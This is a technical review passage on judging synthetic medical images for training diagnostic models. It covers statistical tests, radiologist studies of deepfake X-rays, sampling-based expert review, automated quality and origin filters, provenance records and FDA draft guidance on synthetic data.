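Robinson and Turner (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, showed how to test whether two groups of persistence diagrams differ. They used the distances between pairs of diagrams to measure how well the groups separate, then shuffled the group labels many times and repeated the calculation. If 10 of 1,000 random labelings separate the groups at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is about 0.01.

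A shuffling test at the 5% level guarantees that, if the real and synthetic images come from the same distribution, it will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the data don't follow a bell curve, but it requires the images to be interchangeable when there is no true difference. Four mammograms of one woman resemble one another, for example, so the program would have to shuffle whole patients, not single images. If Gel and colleagues' test also relies on shuffling, it has the same guarantee and the same requirement.

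A quality gate mainly needs to limit how often a bad synthetic set passes, but this guarantee only limits how often a good one fails. A developer can also make passing easier by testing fewer images. Deshpande and colleagues measured how far each mammogram outline lay from the average patient's and compared about 9,000 real and 9,000 synthetic images. For the diffusion set, the cumulative distributions of these distances were at most 6.8 percentage points apart, yet the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. With 100 images in each group, the gap would have to reach about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level, so the same synthetic set would probably have passed.

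An equivalence test avoids this problem. The developer states the largest acceptable difference, and the set passes only if the data show that the true difference is smaller. Having too few images therefore leads to failure. Gel describes the goal as having trials with synthetic data reach the same conclusions as trials with real people, which suggests a natural margin. If a trial compares cancer detection at two radiation doses, the synthetic and real versions might have to agree on the change in sensitivity to within two percentage points.

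## Reader studies: what expert review catches

Automated scores can miss errors that a radiologist would notice at once, such as an adult-sized heart in a small child's chest, so developers often ask experts to review a sample of synthetic images. The experts might judge whether each image is real or generated, whether its anatomy is plausible, or whether it shows the disease named in its label. The same images can do well on one task and badly on another. In *SurgRFO* (2026), radiologists reviewed real and synthetic chest X-rays showing surgical objects left inside patients. Their quality ratings did not differ significantly between real and synthetic images, but both readers did moderately well when asked to pick out the synthetic ones.

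### Telling real from generated

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published the best-known recent study, *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 made by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis without knowing the study's purpose. Seven radiologists (41%) noticed that the set contained generated images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

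Once the researchers had warned them that some X-rays were generated, the radiologists told real from generated images with 75% accuracy. Individual results ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the publisher, RSNA. On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, accuracy was 70%. *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* reports that the researchers had screened out images with obvious errors, so accuracy on unscreened images would probably have been higher.

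The second large study used newer generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real X-rays and 1,280 generated ones, all meant to show an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. Two general-purpose models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, made half of the generated images from text alone and the other half by adding the disease to a healthy person's X-ray. The radiologists knew they had to judge each image's origin, but not how many were generated.

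Wang and colleagues' readers identified 56.1% of the images made from text and only 34.0% of the edited ones, or 45.0% overall. They correctly accepted 92.4% of the real images. The average of the overall detection rate and this figure is 68.7%, close to the accuracy of Tordjman's readers, but the two groups made different errors. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five generated images escaped detection. If that refers to the readings with 75% accuracy, those radiologists also mistook about 30% of the real images for generated ones, compared with 7.6% for Wang and colleagues' readers. Much of the difference in detection may therefore reflect how readily the readers called an image generated.

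Wang and colleagues then showed each reader the edited images that he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. Combining the results for both models gives:

| Years of experience | Edited images spotted when shown alone | Missed images identified in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 98% |
| 16 | 30% | 92% |
| 13 | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 12% | 69% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The least experienced reader did worst in both tests, but four readers are too few to separate the effect of experience from individual ability. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams also found no link when they gave 182 radiologists an online test. By contrast, *FreeTumor* (2025) reports that the junior radiologists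 among its 13 readers struggled to identify synthetic tumors on CT.

Familiarity with the body part may matter more than years of practice. In Tordjman's study, musculoskeletal radiologists did better than other specialists. In the online test, radiologists with a relevant specialty classified 80.7% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the rest. The online test had many readers but only 20 generated images, and its results depended heavily on which images the researchers chose. Only 24% of readers correctly classified the most convincing one, a head CT.

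### The cues

Tordjman's readers most often mentioned overly smooth bones (47% of cases), uniform grain or noise (35%) and unnatural soft tissue (30%). They also noticed very symmetrical lungs, unusually straight spines and, on some hand X-rays, missing nail-bed shadows. Fractures looked too clean and often broke only one side of the bone.

Some of these cues matter more for training than others. Smooth ribs may not harm a pneumonia model if they appear equally often in images with and without pneumonia. Clean fracture lines are a bigger problem for a model that detects fractures, because it could learn to rely on a feature that real fractures seldom have.

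Wang and colleagues did not record which cues their readers used to spot generated images. The readers detected generated images of a collapsed lung most often (55.2%), and the researchers suggest that the models may have trouble drawing the thin line at the lung's edge. A classifier needs that line to recognize a collapsed lung.

### Why realism is a poor guide to training value

Telling real images from generated ones matters most when someone presents an image as a patient's record. In an editorial on Tordjman's study, Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna wrote that visual inspection alone may no longer be enough to verify that an image is authentic, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a 'deepfake' x-ray?*.

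For training, showing the right disease matters more than looking real. A clinician was 76% accurate at telling real X-rays from those generated by Nano Banana, but Peng and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic images could recognize pneumonia in real patients.

A realistic image can also have the wrong label. If a developer asks a generator to add pneumonia to a healthy person's X-ray and it returns the X-ray unchanged, the image would be labeled as pneumonia, but no radiologist could identify it as fake. In Wang and colleagues' study, the edited images from OpenAI's model were harder to identify as fake than those from Google's, and stayed closer to the healthy originals. OpenAI's model may have preserved the anatomy better, or it may have drawn the disease too faintly. The readers knew which finding each image was meant to show, so an obviously missing disease might have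 helped them identify some of the fakes, but the researchers did not check this separately.

A good FID can't confirm that the images show the disease either. Across the four combinations of model and method in that study, FID tracked how real the images looked. It was 53 for the images readers identified as synthetic least often (30%) and 144 for those they identified most often (64%).

### Checking anatomy and disease

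To judge anatomy, reviewers need more specific questions than "does this look real?" Three physicians who reviewed synthetic X-ray angiograms for *VeCAS* (2026) gave separate scores for the shape of the vessels, the appearance of the contrast agent and usefulness during a procedure. The imaging scientists in Deshpande and colleagues' mammogram study judged only the shape of the breast. A narrow question makes it clearer what the generator got wrong, but an image with plausible anatomy can still have the wrong label.

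To check the disease, experts can diagnose the images without seeing their labels. Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, had five radiologists sort 103 real and 103 GAN-generated X-rays into four categories:

| Label | Correct on real images | Correct on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61.3% | 80.8% |
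| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No findings | 88.7% | 81.9% |

Myong and colleagues suggest that the GAN exaggerated large, distinctive signs, which made those diseases easier to recognize than in real patients. The readers identified generated lung masses about as often as if they had guessed among four categories. They did better on real lung masses, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and all the images were only 256 pixels wide, which makes small lesions hard to see.

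Adding the generated images to the training data raised one classifier's accuracy on an external dataset from 78.7% to 83.9%, and its AUROC for separating normal from abnormal X-rays from 0.802 to 0.871. Neither figure shows whether the classifier got better at finding lung masses. Labeling every image normal would have given 77% accuracy, because 77% of the test images were normal.

The results also show why a review needs real images as a control. Without them, a developer might blame the generator for the 25.3% recognition rate on synthetic lung masses, although radiologists recognized only 38.5% of the real ones.

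The *RoentMod* review is a better model for checking labels. Two readers examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing which disease the developers had requested, and marked each of eight findings as present, absent or uncertain. Because they looked for all eight, they could notice both missing diseases and unrequested ones. About 93% of the images were counted as realistic, but comments on realism were optional, and an image counted if no reader remarked that it looked artificial. A check for realism alone would have given little warning that many images lacked the requested emphysema or lung nodules.

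### Review as acceptance sampling

Experts can't read every image in a large synthetic set. Reviewing a sample is a form of acceptance sampling, in which a factory inspector checks some items from a batch and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. Suppose a radiologist reads 300 randomly drawn images and finds no defects. If the true defect rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be about 5%:

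$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%. A set of 100,000 images could still contain up to about 1,000 defective ones.

This calculation assumes that the radiologist catches every defect. If the radiologist caught only 45% of them, the rate at which Wang and colleagues' readers caught generated images, the limit would rise to about 2.2%, or 2,200 images. Detecting a wrong diagnosis is a different task from spotting a generated image, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. A developer can measure it by hiding images with known defects in the sample.

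Readers also flag some images that have no defects. At the 7.6% false-alarm rate in Wang and colleagues' study, a reader would wrongly flag about 23 of 300 such images, so a second expert would have to confirm each reported defect before it counted.

Even with perfect readers, a 300-image check that allows no defects often rejects good sets. A set with a 0.1% defect rate would fail 26% of the time. Reading about 470 images and allowing one defect gives the same assurance that the defect rate is below 1%, but fails that good set only about 8% of the time. The developer has to choose the rule beforehand and can't keep drawing new samples until one passes. A set with a 1% defect rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-image check in one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

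### Defects in rare groups

A random sample gives little information about small groups. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 images are meant to show a rare tumor, and the generator draws it wrongly in half of them. Those 100 images are 0.1% of the set, so a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The developer would then correctly conclude that the overall defect rate is below 1% but miss the errors in the tumor images.

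Such errors are a particular risk for rare conditions, as the radiologist John Mongan says in Zimmer's *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images* (2026).

Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of images from each group, makes such defects much easier to find. If the developer draws just ten images of the rare tumor, the chance that all ten are sound is only 0.1%. Finding a less common defect takes more images:

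| Images read from a group, with no defects found | Highest likely defect rate if readers catch every defect | If they catch 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 58% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

A 5% limit for each of 20 groups would require 1,180 images. The developer can form groups only from recorded information, such as the disease, age and sex in the prompt. If an unusual form of a tumor has the same label as the usual form, stratifying by label won't separate the two. Reviewers could also read the images that an anatomical check ranks as most abnormal, but those images aren't a random sample, so their defect rate wouldn't be an estimate of the rate in the whole set.

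### Disagreement, fatigue and cost

In Wang and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement among readers was only 0.31 out of 1 for images made from text and 0.13 for edited ones. A developer who relied on one reader could therefore pass or fail the same set depending on the reader.

Voting helps when most readers are usually right. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), an eye-tracking study, radiologists were about 80% accurate individually and 96.7% accurate when they voted. But voting makes detection worse when most readers miss the problem. If three readers each caught 34% of generated images, as with the edited X-rays, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch only 27%. Flagging an image whenever at least one reader objects would catch 71%, but would raise the false alarm rate from 7.6% to 21%.

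The radiologists in the eye-tracking study took about nine seconds to judge whether a synthetic image was real and about 30 seconds to diagnose one. At 30 seconds each, 300 images take two and a half hours, the 1,180 images in the stratified sample take about ten hours, and all 100,000 would take more than 800. Using two readers doubles the total reading time. Judging whether an image is real is much faster than diagnosing it, which may help explain why that task is so common, but it reveals less about training value than any other reader task.

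Long sessions can tire readers, and rare defects make it harder to stay alert. Wang and colleagues say that their readers' vigilance may have been affected because 80% of the images in the study were generated. With a defect rate of 1%, a radiologist who spends 30 seconds on each image would see a defect about once every 50 minutes. Hiding some known defects among the images near the end of a session would show whether the reader was still catching them.

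### What readers cannot see

A generator fingerprint can be too faint for any expert to notice. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that its trained detector significantly outperformed human experts on six kinds of medical image. The *RoentMod* paper also warns that the tool's edits may leave changes too subtle for human readers to see.

A radiologist who reads one image at a time also cannot judge the set as a whole. An exact copy of a training patient's scan would look real and show the right disease. If a disease is missing from the set, no individual image will reveal that.

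## Detector and classifier filters

Checking every synthetic image instead of a sample requires a quality filter, which scores each image automatically and rejects those that miss a cutoff. The score may measure how real the image looks, whether it shows the disease on its label, how close it is to real images, or how well it meets written criteria.

### How each kind of filter works

A real-or-fake discriminator, like the one in a GAN, can filter out the images that look most clearly generated. *AURAD* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a small discriminator to remove synthetic chest X-rays with artifacts such as unrealistic "L" and "R" side markers.

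This works only if the discriminator is fairly weak. A strong one can detect the generator's fingerprint in every image, including the sound ones. The origin detector that Shahriyar and colleagues built flagged all 1,000 test X-rays from the generator whose images it had trained on, so using it to filter training data would have removed all of them.

A disease classifier instead checks whether the image matches its label. If the prompt specified pneumonia and a classifier trained on real X-rays finds little sign of it, the filter drops the image. The generator in Ding and colleagues' study works in two stages, each followed by a check. It first draws a mask of the organs and the diseased areas. A rule-based program measures where the diseased areas overlap the organs and describes the result in words. If the description doesn't match the prompt, the generator redraws the mask. The generator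 then turns the mask into an X-ray, and a pretrained classifier checks it for the requested diseases.

The first of these checks relies on rules that grade an enlarged heart as "mild" if it is less than half as wide as the chest, a ratio that radiologists usually consider normal. A mask with a normal-sized heart could therefore pass as a match for "mild cardiomegaly".

*FreeTumor* adds synthetic tumors to CT scans of healthy organs, and its filter measures how much of each tumor another network can recognize. The generator draws the tumor inside a mask. A segmentation network trained on real tumors then marks every voxel (3D pixel) that it classifies as tumor, and the score is the share of the mask that it marks:

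$$P = \frac{\text{mask voxels marked as tumor}}{\text{all mask voxels}}$$

If the mask has 1,000 voxels and the network marks 650 of them, $P$ is 0.65, which is below the cutoff of 0.7, so the program puts the healthy tissue back and the scan enters training without the synthetic tumor.

A feature-distance filter compares synthetic images with real ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedDiff-FT*, painted synthetic lesions into skin photographs and ultrasounds, using a generator fine-tuned on about 30 examples. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, turned each image into a list of numbers. The filter then calculated the cosine similarity between the list for a generated image, $a$, and the list for a real one, $b$:

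$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The filter keeps only images in a middle band, because those below it are probably failures and those above it may be near-copies that add nothing new. A band from 0.60 to 0.95, for example, would exclude images that score 0.40 or 0.98. Xie and colleagues don't give the limits they used. The filters in He and colleagues' contamination experiment and in HistoGAN also relied on feature distance. HistoGAN's filter had no upper limit on similarity, so it could not have removed copies.

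If the comparison covers the whole image, the similarity score may be a poor measure of the lesion's quality. The generator changes only the lesion area of a real image, so even a badly drawn lesion could score high.

The newest kind of filter uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, to score each image against a rubric. Shahriyar and colleagues used MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google. Their rubric covers whether the picture is a chest X-ray that can be assessed, how visible the chest structures are, and how severe any structural artifacts are. An image passes if it scores at least 3 out of 4 for visibility and no more than 1 out of 4 for artifacts. Such a filter needs no training, and a developer can change it by editing the rubric.

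MedGemma rejected all 60 test pictures that were not X-rays, such as blank fields and random noise. It was much worse at telling damaged X-rays from their originals. The researchers blurred 300 X-rays, lowered their resolution or added noise, and had MedGemma rate every damaged copy and its original. The original got the better rating in only 36% of 1,800 pairs, the damaged copy did in 24%, and the two tied in 38%. The rest had no usable reply. For generated X-rays from SynthCheX, a public collection, the damaged copy got the better rating more often than the original, in 197 pairs against 142.

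Two such filters can also disagree. SynthCheX had already been screened with another vision-language system, yet only 53.1% of its images passed MedGemma's check, compared with 74.7% of real X-rays. Shahriyar and colleagues trained no diagnostic model, so they didn't test whether the images that passed were better for training.

### Training with and without a filter

Three projects trained models on both filtered and unfiltered synthetic images. The scores below are Dice overlap, except in the first row, which gives mean average precision. That measure combines how many lesions a model finds with how many false alarms it raises. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The last four rows are averages over five image collections.

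| Filter and task | Real only | Real and unfiltered synthetic | Real and filtered synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, lesions on chest X-rays | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| *FreeTumor* (2025), liver tumors | 0.586 | 0.623 | 0.655 |
| *FreeTumor* (2024), three types of tumor | 0.679 | 0.723 | 0.744 |
| Xie and colleagues, UPerNet | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| Xie and colleagues, DeepLabV3 Plus | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.843 |
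| Xie and colleagues, Swin Transformer | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Xie and colleagues, nnU-Net | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.856 |

In the chest X-ray study, filtering accounts for most of the gain over training on real images alone. The ablation turned all the checks on or off together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also covered only the collection that supplied most of the training images. On outside collections, Ding and colleagues compared real-only training with the complete pipeline, with uneven results. On VinDr, a Vietnamese collection, the average score rose from 0.204 to 0.218, but the score for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.301 to 0.217, even though the synthetic images behind that drop had passed the filter.

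The paper also reports that a pretrained classifier recognized diseases better in filtered images (AUROC 0.593) than in unfiltered ones (0.574) or real ones (0.576). This adds little evidence that the filter works, because a filter that keeps the images one classifier recognizes will tend to raise the score from another. The pretrained classifier also did little better than chance on real X-rays, so its scores are a poor measure of the quality of synthetic ones.

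*FreeTumor* provides stronger evidence because the developers repeated the liver experiment five times, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The size of the benefit is less certain because another ablation in the same paper gives the unfiltered score as 0.643 instead of 0.623, which would cut the filter's gain from 0.032 to 0.012.

The developers also train their generator to produce tumors that the filter's network will recognize, so the generator and the filter are not independent. The 2024 version of *FreeTumor* partly addresses this by applying the filter to tumors from DiffTumor, a separate diffusion model that was not trained against the filter. Average Dice rose from 0.705 to 0.728, a gain about as large as for the developers' own generator, although both generators were trained on much the same public tumor collections.

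Xie and colleagues' filter helped the UPerNet and DeepLabV3 Plus models but did not change the average for the other two, including nnU-Net, the most accurate of the four. It raised Dice in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, but by less than 0.005 in 11 of them. The largest gain, 0.023, came from a set of 200 skin images, at most 40 of which were used for testing. The paper does not report variation between training runs, so most of these differences could be noise.

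All these ablations compare a filtered set with a larger unfiltered one. A useful third arm would drop the same number of synthetic images at random, to separate the effect of choosing better images from the effect of using fewer. The theory of error floors suggests that a smaller synthetic share can help by itself.

### Lost variety and shared blind spots

If dropping the worst images helps, dropping more of them might seem better still. The developers of *FreeTumor* tested this by changing how much of a synthetic tumor the network had to recognize:

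| Share of the tumor recognized | Dice, liver tumors (*FreeTumor*, 2025) | Dice, three types of tumor (*FreeTumor*, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| At least 50% | 0.635 | 0.735 |
| At least 70% | 0.655 | 0.744 |
| At least 90% | 0.640 | 0.740 |

The strictest filter lost part of the gain in both versions. The developers chose 70% because it did best in this comparison, so its scores may be slightly inflated. They also note that tumors that look slightly worse can add useful variation and make the model more robust. Ding and colleagues say they avoid general-purpose filters such as BiomedCLIP because these reduce variety. In Prakash and colleagues' trial, BiomedCLIP removed about 40% of the benefit of synthetic images.

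A more basic limitation is that a low score from a disease classifier can mean either that the label is wrong or that the case is hard. If the filter drops X-rays with faint, early pneumonia along with X-rays of clear lungs mislabeled as pneumonia, the developer sees only that the remaining images match their labels better.

*FreeTumor* reports that a standard segmentation network trained only on real scans detected 49.7% of real tumors and lesions under 2 cm. Any overlap with the true outline counted as a detection. The filter uses a similar network but requires 70% coverage. If that network is no better at finding small tumors, the filter would reject at least half of the real ones. The synthetic tumors that pass are mostly those the network can already find.

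However, the downstream model in the same study detected 66.1% of the small lesions, so training on filtered tumors did not limit it to those the first network could find. The downstream model had trained on many more small tumors, against many more backgrounds. The developers tested the cutoffs on overall Dice, not on small lesions, so a looser cutoff for small tumors might have worked even better.

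### Rejecting images of sick patients

A filter may also drop sound images because the patient is ill. When Shahriyar and colleagues ran MedGemma's quality check on 2,297 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pass rate depended heavily on the kind of patient:

| Real X-rays | Passed the quality check |
|---|---|
| No finding in the report | 83.4% |
| At least one finding | 55.1% |
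| Standard view, taken from behind | 83.1% |
| View taken from the front, often at the bedside | 47.5% |

Under the rubric, MedGemma was not supposed to count disease, medical devices or bedside positioning as failures in themselves. Some of the rejections may still be fair, since bedside X-rays of very sick patients are often technically poor. Either way, the check would leave a training set with a smaller share of X-rays with findings, which made up 31% of the images before the check and 23% of those that passed.

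An origin detector can have the same problem even when its overall error rate is low. One version, built on MedGemma's image encoder, wrongly flagged 4.7% of the real NIH X-rays, close to its 5% target. The rate was 2.4% for X-rays without findings and 9.8% for those with them.

Developers can check a filter for this bias by running it on real images and comparing pass rates for each disease, scanner type and patient group. If diseased images fail much more often than healthy ones, a separate cutoff for each group might help. Generating replacements for the rejected images would restore the number of diseased images but not the unusual forms of the disease, because the replacements would have to pass the same filter.

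### Setting a cutoff for an origin detector

The filters described so far screen images that the developer knows are synthetic. An archive that accepts outside scans doesn't know which ones are synthetic, and someone could submit a generated X-ray as the record of a real examination. In October 2026, Shahriyar and colleagues tested how well an automated intake check would catch such images.

They first used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. A simple classifier then learned to separate 1,500 real NIH X-rays from 1,500 made by a generator called Cheff. It gave each new image $x$ a score $s(x)$, with higher scores for images that looked more synthetic. To choose a cutoff, the researchers scored another $n = 3{,}000$ real NIH X-rays and calculated a conformal p-value for each new image:

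$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of the } n \text{ real images with a score of at least } s(x)}{n + 1}$$

The filter flagged an image if $p(x)$ was 0.05 or less. With 3,000 real images for comparison, that means at most 149 of them scored at least as high as the flagged image. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of real images look at least as suspicious, not that the image has a 3% chance of being real.

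The rule guarantees that, on average, the detector will flag at most 5% of new real images. This holds only if the detector is fixed in advance and the new images come from the same mix of patients, scanners and file processing as the comparison images. The guarantee doesn't cover how many synthetic images the detector catches. A detector that assigned scores at random would also meet the guarantee, but it would catch only about 5% of synthetic images.

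### Results at the archive's door

On new NIH X-rays, the detector stayed within its target false-positive rate, flagging 110 of 2,297 real images (4.8%). It also flagged 4,677 of 5,000 SynthCheX images (93.5%), although it had not been trained on images from that generator. The intake check required images to pass both this detector and MedGemma's quality check, and 152 of the 5,000 SynthCheX images passed both.

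The combined check also excluded 662 of the 2,297 real X-rays (28.8%). The quality check excluded 580 of these, including 78 for which MedGemma gave no usable answer, and the origin detector excluded only 82 more. An archive that wanted to lose fewer real scans would therefore have to start by revising the quality rubric.

JPEG compression made the detector much less accurate. On 1,000 images from each collection, it separated SynthCheX from NIH X-rays with an AUROC of 0.987, but this fell to 0.841 after compression at a common setting (quality 75). Compression also made real images look more synthetic, so the detector flagged 82% of the real X-rays at the original cutoff. Recalculating the cutoff from compressed real images reduced false alarms to 6.5%, but the detector then caught only 48.6% of SynthCheX images. Training the detector on compressed and resized images worked much better.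 It caught 90.6% of SynthCheX images, with 4.1% false alarms.

A change of hospital was harder to correct. The researchers ran the detectors, with their NIH cutoffs, on 957 real X-rays from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University:

| Detector | SynthCheX images flagged | Real NIH images flagged | Real Open-I images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (main detector) | 93.5% | 4.8% | 59.4% |
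| DINOv3, trained on processed images too | 92.9% | 4.2% | 51.5% |
| MedGemma's image encoder | 93.5% | 4.7% | 15.9% |
| Six simple pixel statistics | 55.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The guarantee applies only to images from the same distribution as the NIH images used to set the cutoff, so the main detector's false alarms on Open-I do not violate it. Training on compressed images hardly helped on Open-I. MedGemma's encoder did much better, perhaps because it was trained on medical images, but its false alarm rate was still three times the intended rate.

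The last row suggests that much of the signal may have nothing to do with anatomy. A classifier that used only six statistics, such as average brightness and the amount of fine detail, caught more than half of the SynthCheX images. Differences in how each collection stores and processes its files could explain part of this result.

A receiving hospital could recalculate the cutoff from its own real scans, which would bring false alarms back to about 5%. As with compression, the detector might then catch far fewer synthetic images. The hospital would have to measure this with generated images processed the same way as its own files. Recalculating the cutoff also requires scans known to be real, so the detector can't be the first check on an archive whose contents are already in doubt.

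Switching to an existing detector can still leave many errors. Shahriyar and colleagues also tested MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model trained to find tampering in parts of medical images. It misclassified 59.3% of 300 real NIH X-rays as fake and 42.3% of 300 Cheff images as real.

### Why most flagged images would be real

Even if the detector works as well as it did on NIH images, most of the X-rays it flags could be genuine. Suppose an archive receives 100,000 X-rays and 1% of them are synthetic. The detector flags 93.5% of the 1,000 synthetic images, which is 935. It also flags 4.8% of the 99,000 real ones, which is 4,752. The share of flagged images that are synthetic is:

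$$\frac{935}{935 + 4{,}752} \approx 16\%$$

About five of every six flagged images are therefore real. A stricter cutoff helps, while a change of hospital can make the flags almost worthless:

| Cutoff and source of the real images | Synthetic images flagged | Real images flagged | Share of flagged images that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% cutoff, NIH | 935 | 4,752 | 16% |
| 1% cutoff, NIH | 868 | 1,121 | 44% |
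| 5% cutoff, real images like Open-I's | 935 | 58,806 | 1.6% |

The last row assumes that the detector still catches 93.5% of synthetic images. With the 1% cutoff, the archive wrongly flags about 3,600 fewer real X-rays but misses 132 synthetic ones instead of 65.

An unflagged image is less likely to be synthetic than an unchecked one. With the 5% cutoff on NIH-like images, only 65 of the 94,313 unflagged images (0.07%) are synthetic. This makes the detector useful for deciding which submissions need more scrutiny. Rejecting every flagged image would discard thousands of real scans, but asking the submitting hospital for the examination record would resolve most cases.

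### Why origin does not measure training value

An origin detector estimates where an image came from, which a developer who generated the images already knows. Using the detector to choose training images would favor those with the weakest generator fingerprint, whether or not they showed the right disease. Of the 5,000 SynthCheX images, this would keep the 323 that the detector did not flag. Of those, 47% passed MedGemma's quality check, compared with 53% of the whole set.

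Images made entirely from real patient data can still be poor training data. In a comparison in the 2024 version of *FreeTumor*, the developers cut real tumors out of CT scans and pasted them into healthy regions, where the surroundings were wrong for them. Average Dice was 0.551, compared with 0.679 for ordinary real scans.

Removing the images that a detector flags does not reliably prevent shortcut learning, because another network may still pick up faint traces that the detector misses. Using the same share of synthetic images for every label is safer, but it requires knowing for certain which images are synthetic.

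### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record shows where an image came from without analysis of its pixels. The registry that Shahriyar and colleagues built stores the results of the quality check and the origin detector separately. A third entry states whether outside evidence supports the claim that an examination took place, using the values "verified", "unsupported" or "unknown". The registry also records the image's declared purpose, either a clinical record or training data.

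To verify a claim, the registry checks a digital signature on the examination record, which must come from a source outside the submitter's control. A hash, a short code calculated from the image file, ties the signature to the image and changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Compressing or resizing a scan also changes its hash, so the registry accepts signed receipts that link a processed copy to the original.

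The researchers tested the rules on eight X-rays in 24 combinations of claim and purpose. The registry rejected every unsupported claim of a clinical examination and admitted the declared synthetic images as training data. Adding the two pixel checks reduced the number of real patients' scans that the archive accepted to two of the four verified examinations. The test shows that the rules work as designed, but it used too few images to show how often they would fail in practice. The team did not connect the registry to a hospital's image archive.

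Records can also get lost when images move between archives. Another test removed the verification fields from exported files. An importer that accepted the submitted claims without checking them recorded them as trusted, while one that recalculated the hashes marked them "unknown". The second approach is safer, but it would mark most older scans "unknown", since few have signed records.

A verified record does not establish that an image is good enough to train on. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing, but the signer may have recorded false information, so an archive also has to decide whose signatures to accept.

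## Regulatory documents and the record of authorised devices

An archive can set its own rules for accepting images, but a company that sells a diagnostic model has to satisfy a regulator. Regulators publish several kinds of text, and only laws and regulations are binding. Final guidance contains an agency's recommendations, but companies may meet the law in another way. Draft guidance contains proposed recommendations, and a discussion paper is a request for opinions.

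An agency's research has no legal force, even when it produces tools that companies can use, such as the seven criteria and the ScoreCard toolkit that FDA scientists developed. In a talk transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Grand Rounds on Synthetic Data* (2024), Elena Sizikova of the FDA said that the agency's science tools do not replace the other tools it uses to review devices. The FDA can release a science tool in less than a year, while guidance typically takes three to six years and technical standards five to twelve. A good ScoreCard report may help a company make its case, but it does not satisfy any FDA requirement by itself.

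### What the FDA recommends for training and test data

The main US text is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 7, 2025 on what companies should include when they apply to market a device that contains AI. It was still labelled "Draft" on FDA's website in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required.

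The FDA defines synthetic data as data created artificially, for instance by statistical modeling or computer simulation. It adds that such data generally contain no real or specific information about individuals. Some generated scans do not fit that description because they are copies of patients' scans in the training data.

One recommendation in the draft deals directly with synthetic data. A company that uses synthetic data for training or testing to support an application should explain in full how it generated the data and why they are fit for their purpose. The recommendation does not specify a metric, pass mark or maximum share of synthetic data, so the company has to choose its own evidence.

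Suppose a company trains a pneumonia model on real and synthetic X-rays. The FDA's draft also recommends describing the rules for including and excluding data, which would cover a quality filter and its cutoff. If the company pretrained the model, it should identify the data set it used, even if the images were synthetic. It should describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one.

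Labels are harder to document. The FDA asks companies how they established the reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition) and how uncertain it is. For a real X-ray, that evidence might be a later CT scan or the agreement of several radiologists. An X-ray generated from the prompt "pneumonia" doesn't correspond to a real patient, so the company can report only the prompt and how often experts or a classifier found pneumonia in the generated images.

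The draft also warns about shortcuts, giving as examples a data set in which the same instrument imaged all the diseased cases, and photographs of melanoma that include a ruler. The FDA notes that such cues are especially hard to find if the test data contain them too. A generator fingerprint that appears only on diseased images would cause the same problem.

For this reason, the recommendations on test data may protect patients more than the one on synthetic data. Test data should be independent of the training data, inaccessible to the developers and generally from different hospitals. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Companies should process test images only in ways that match real use. They should also set success criteria in advance, justify the number of patients, and report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics,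 hospital and equipment.

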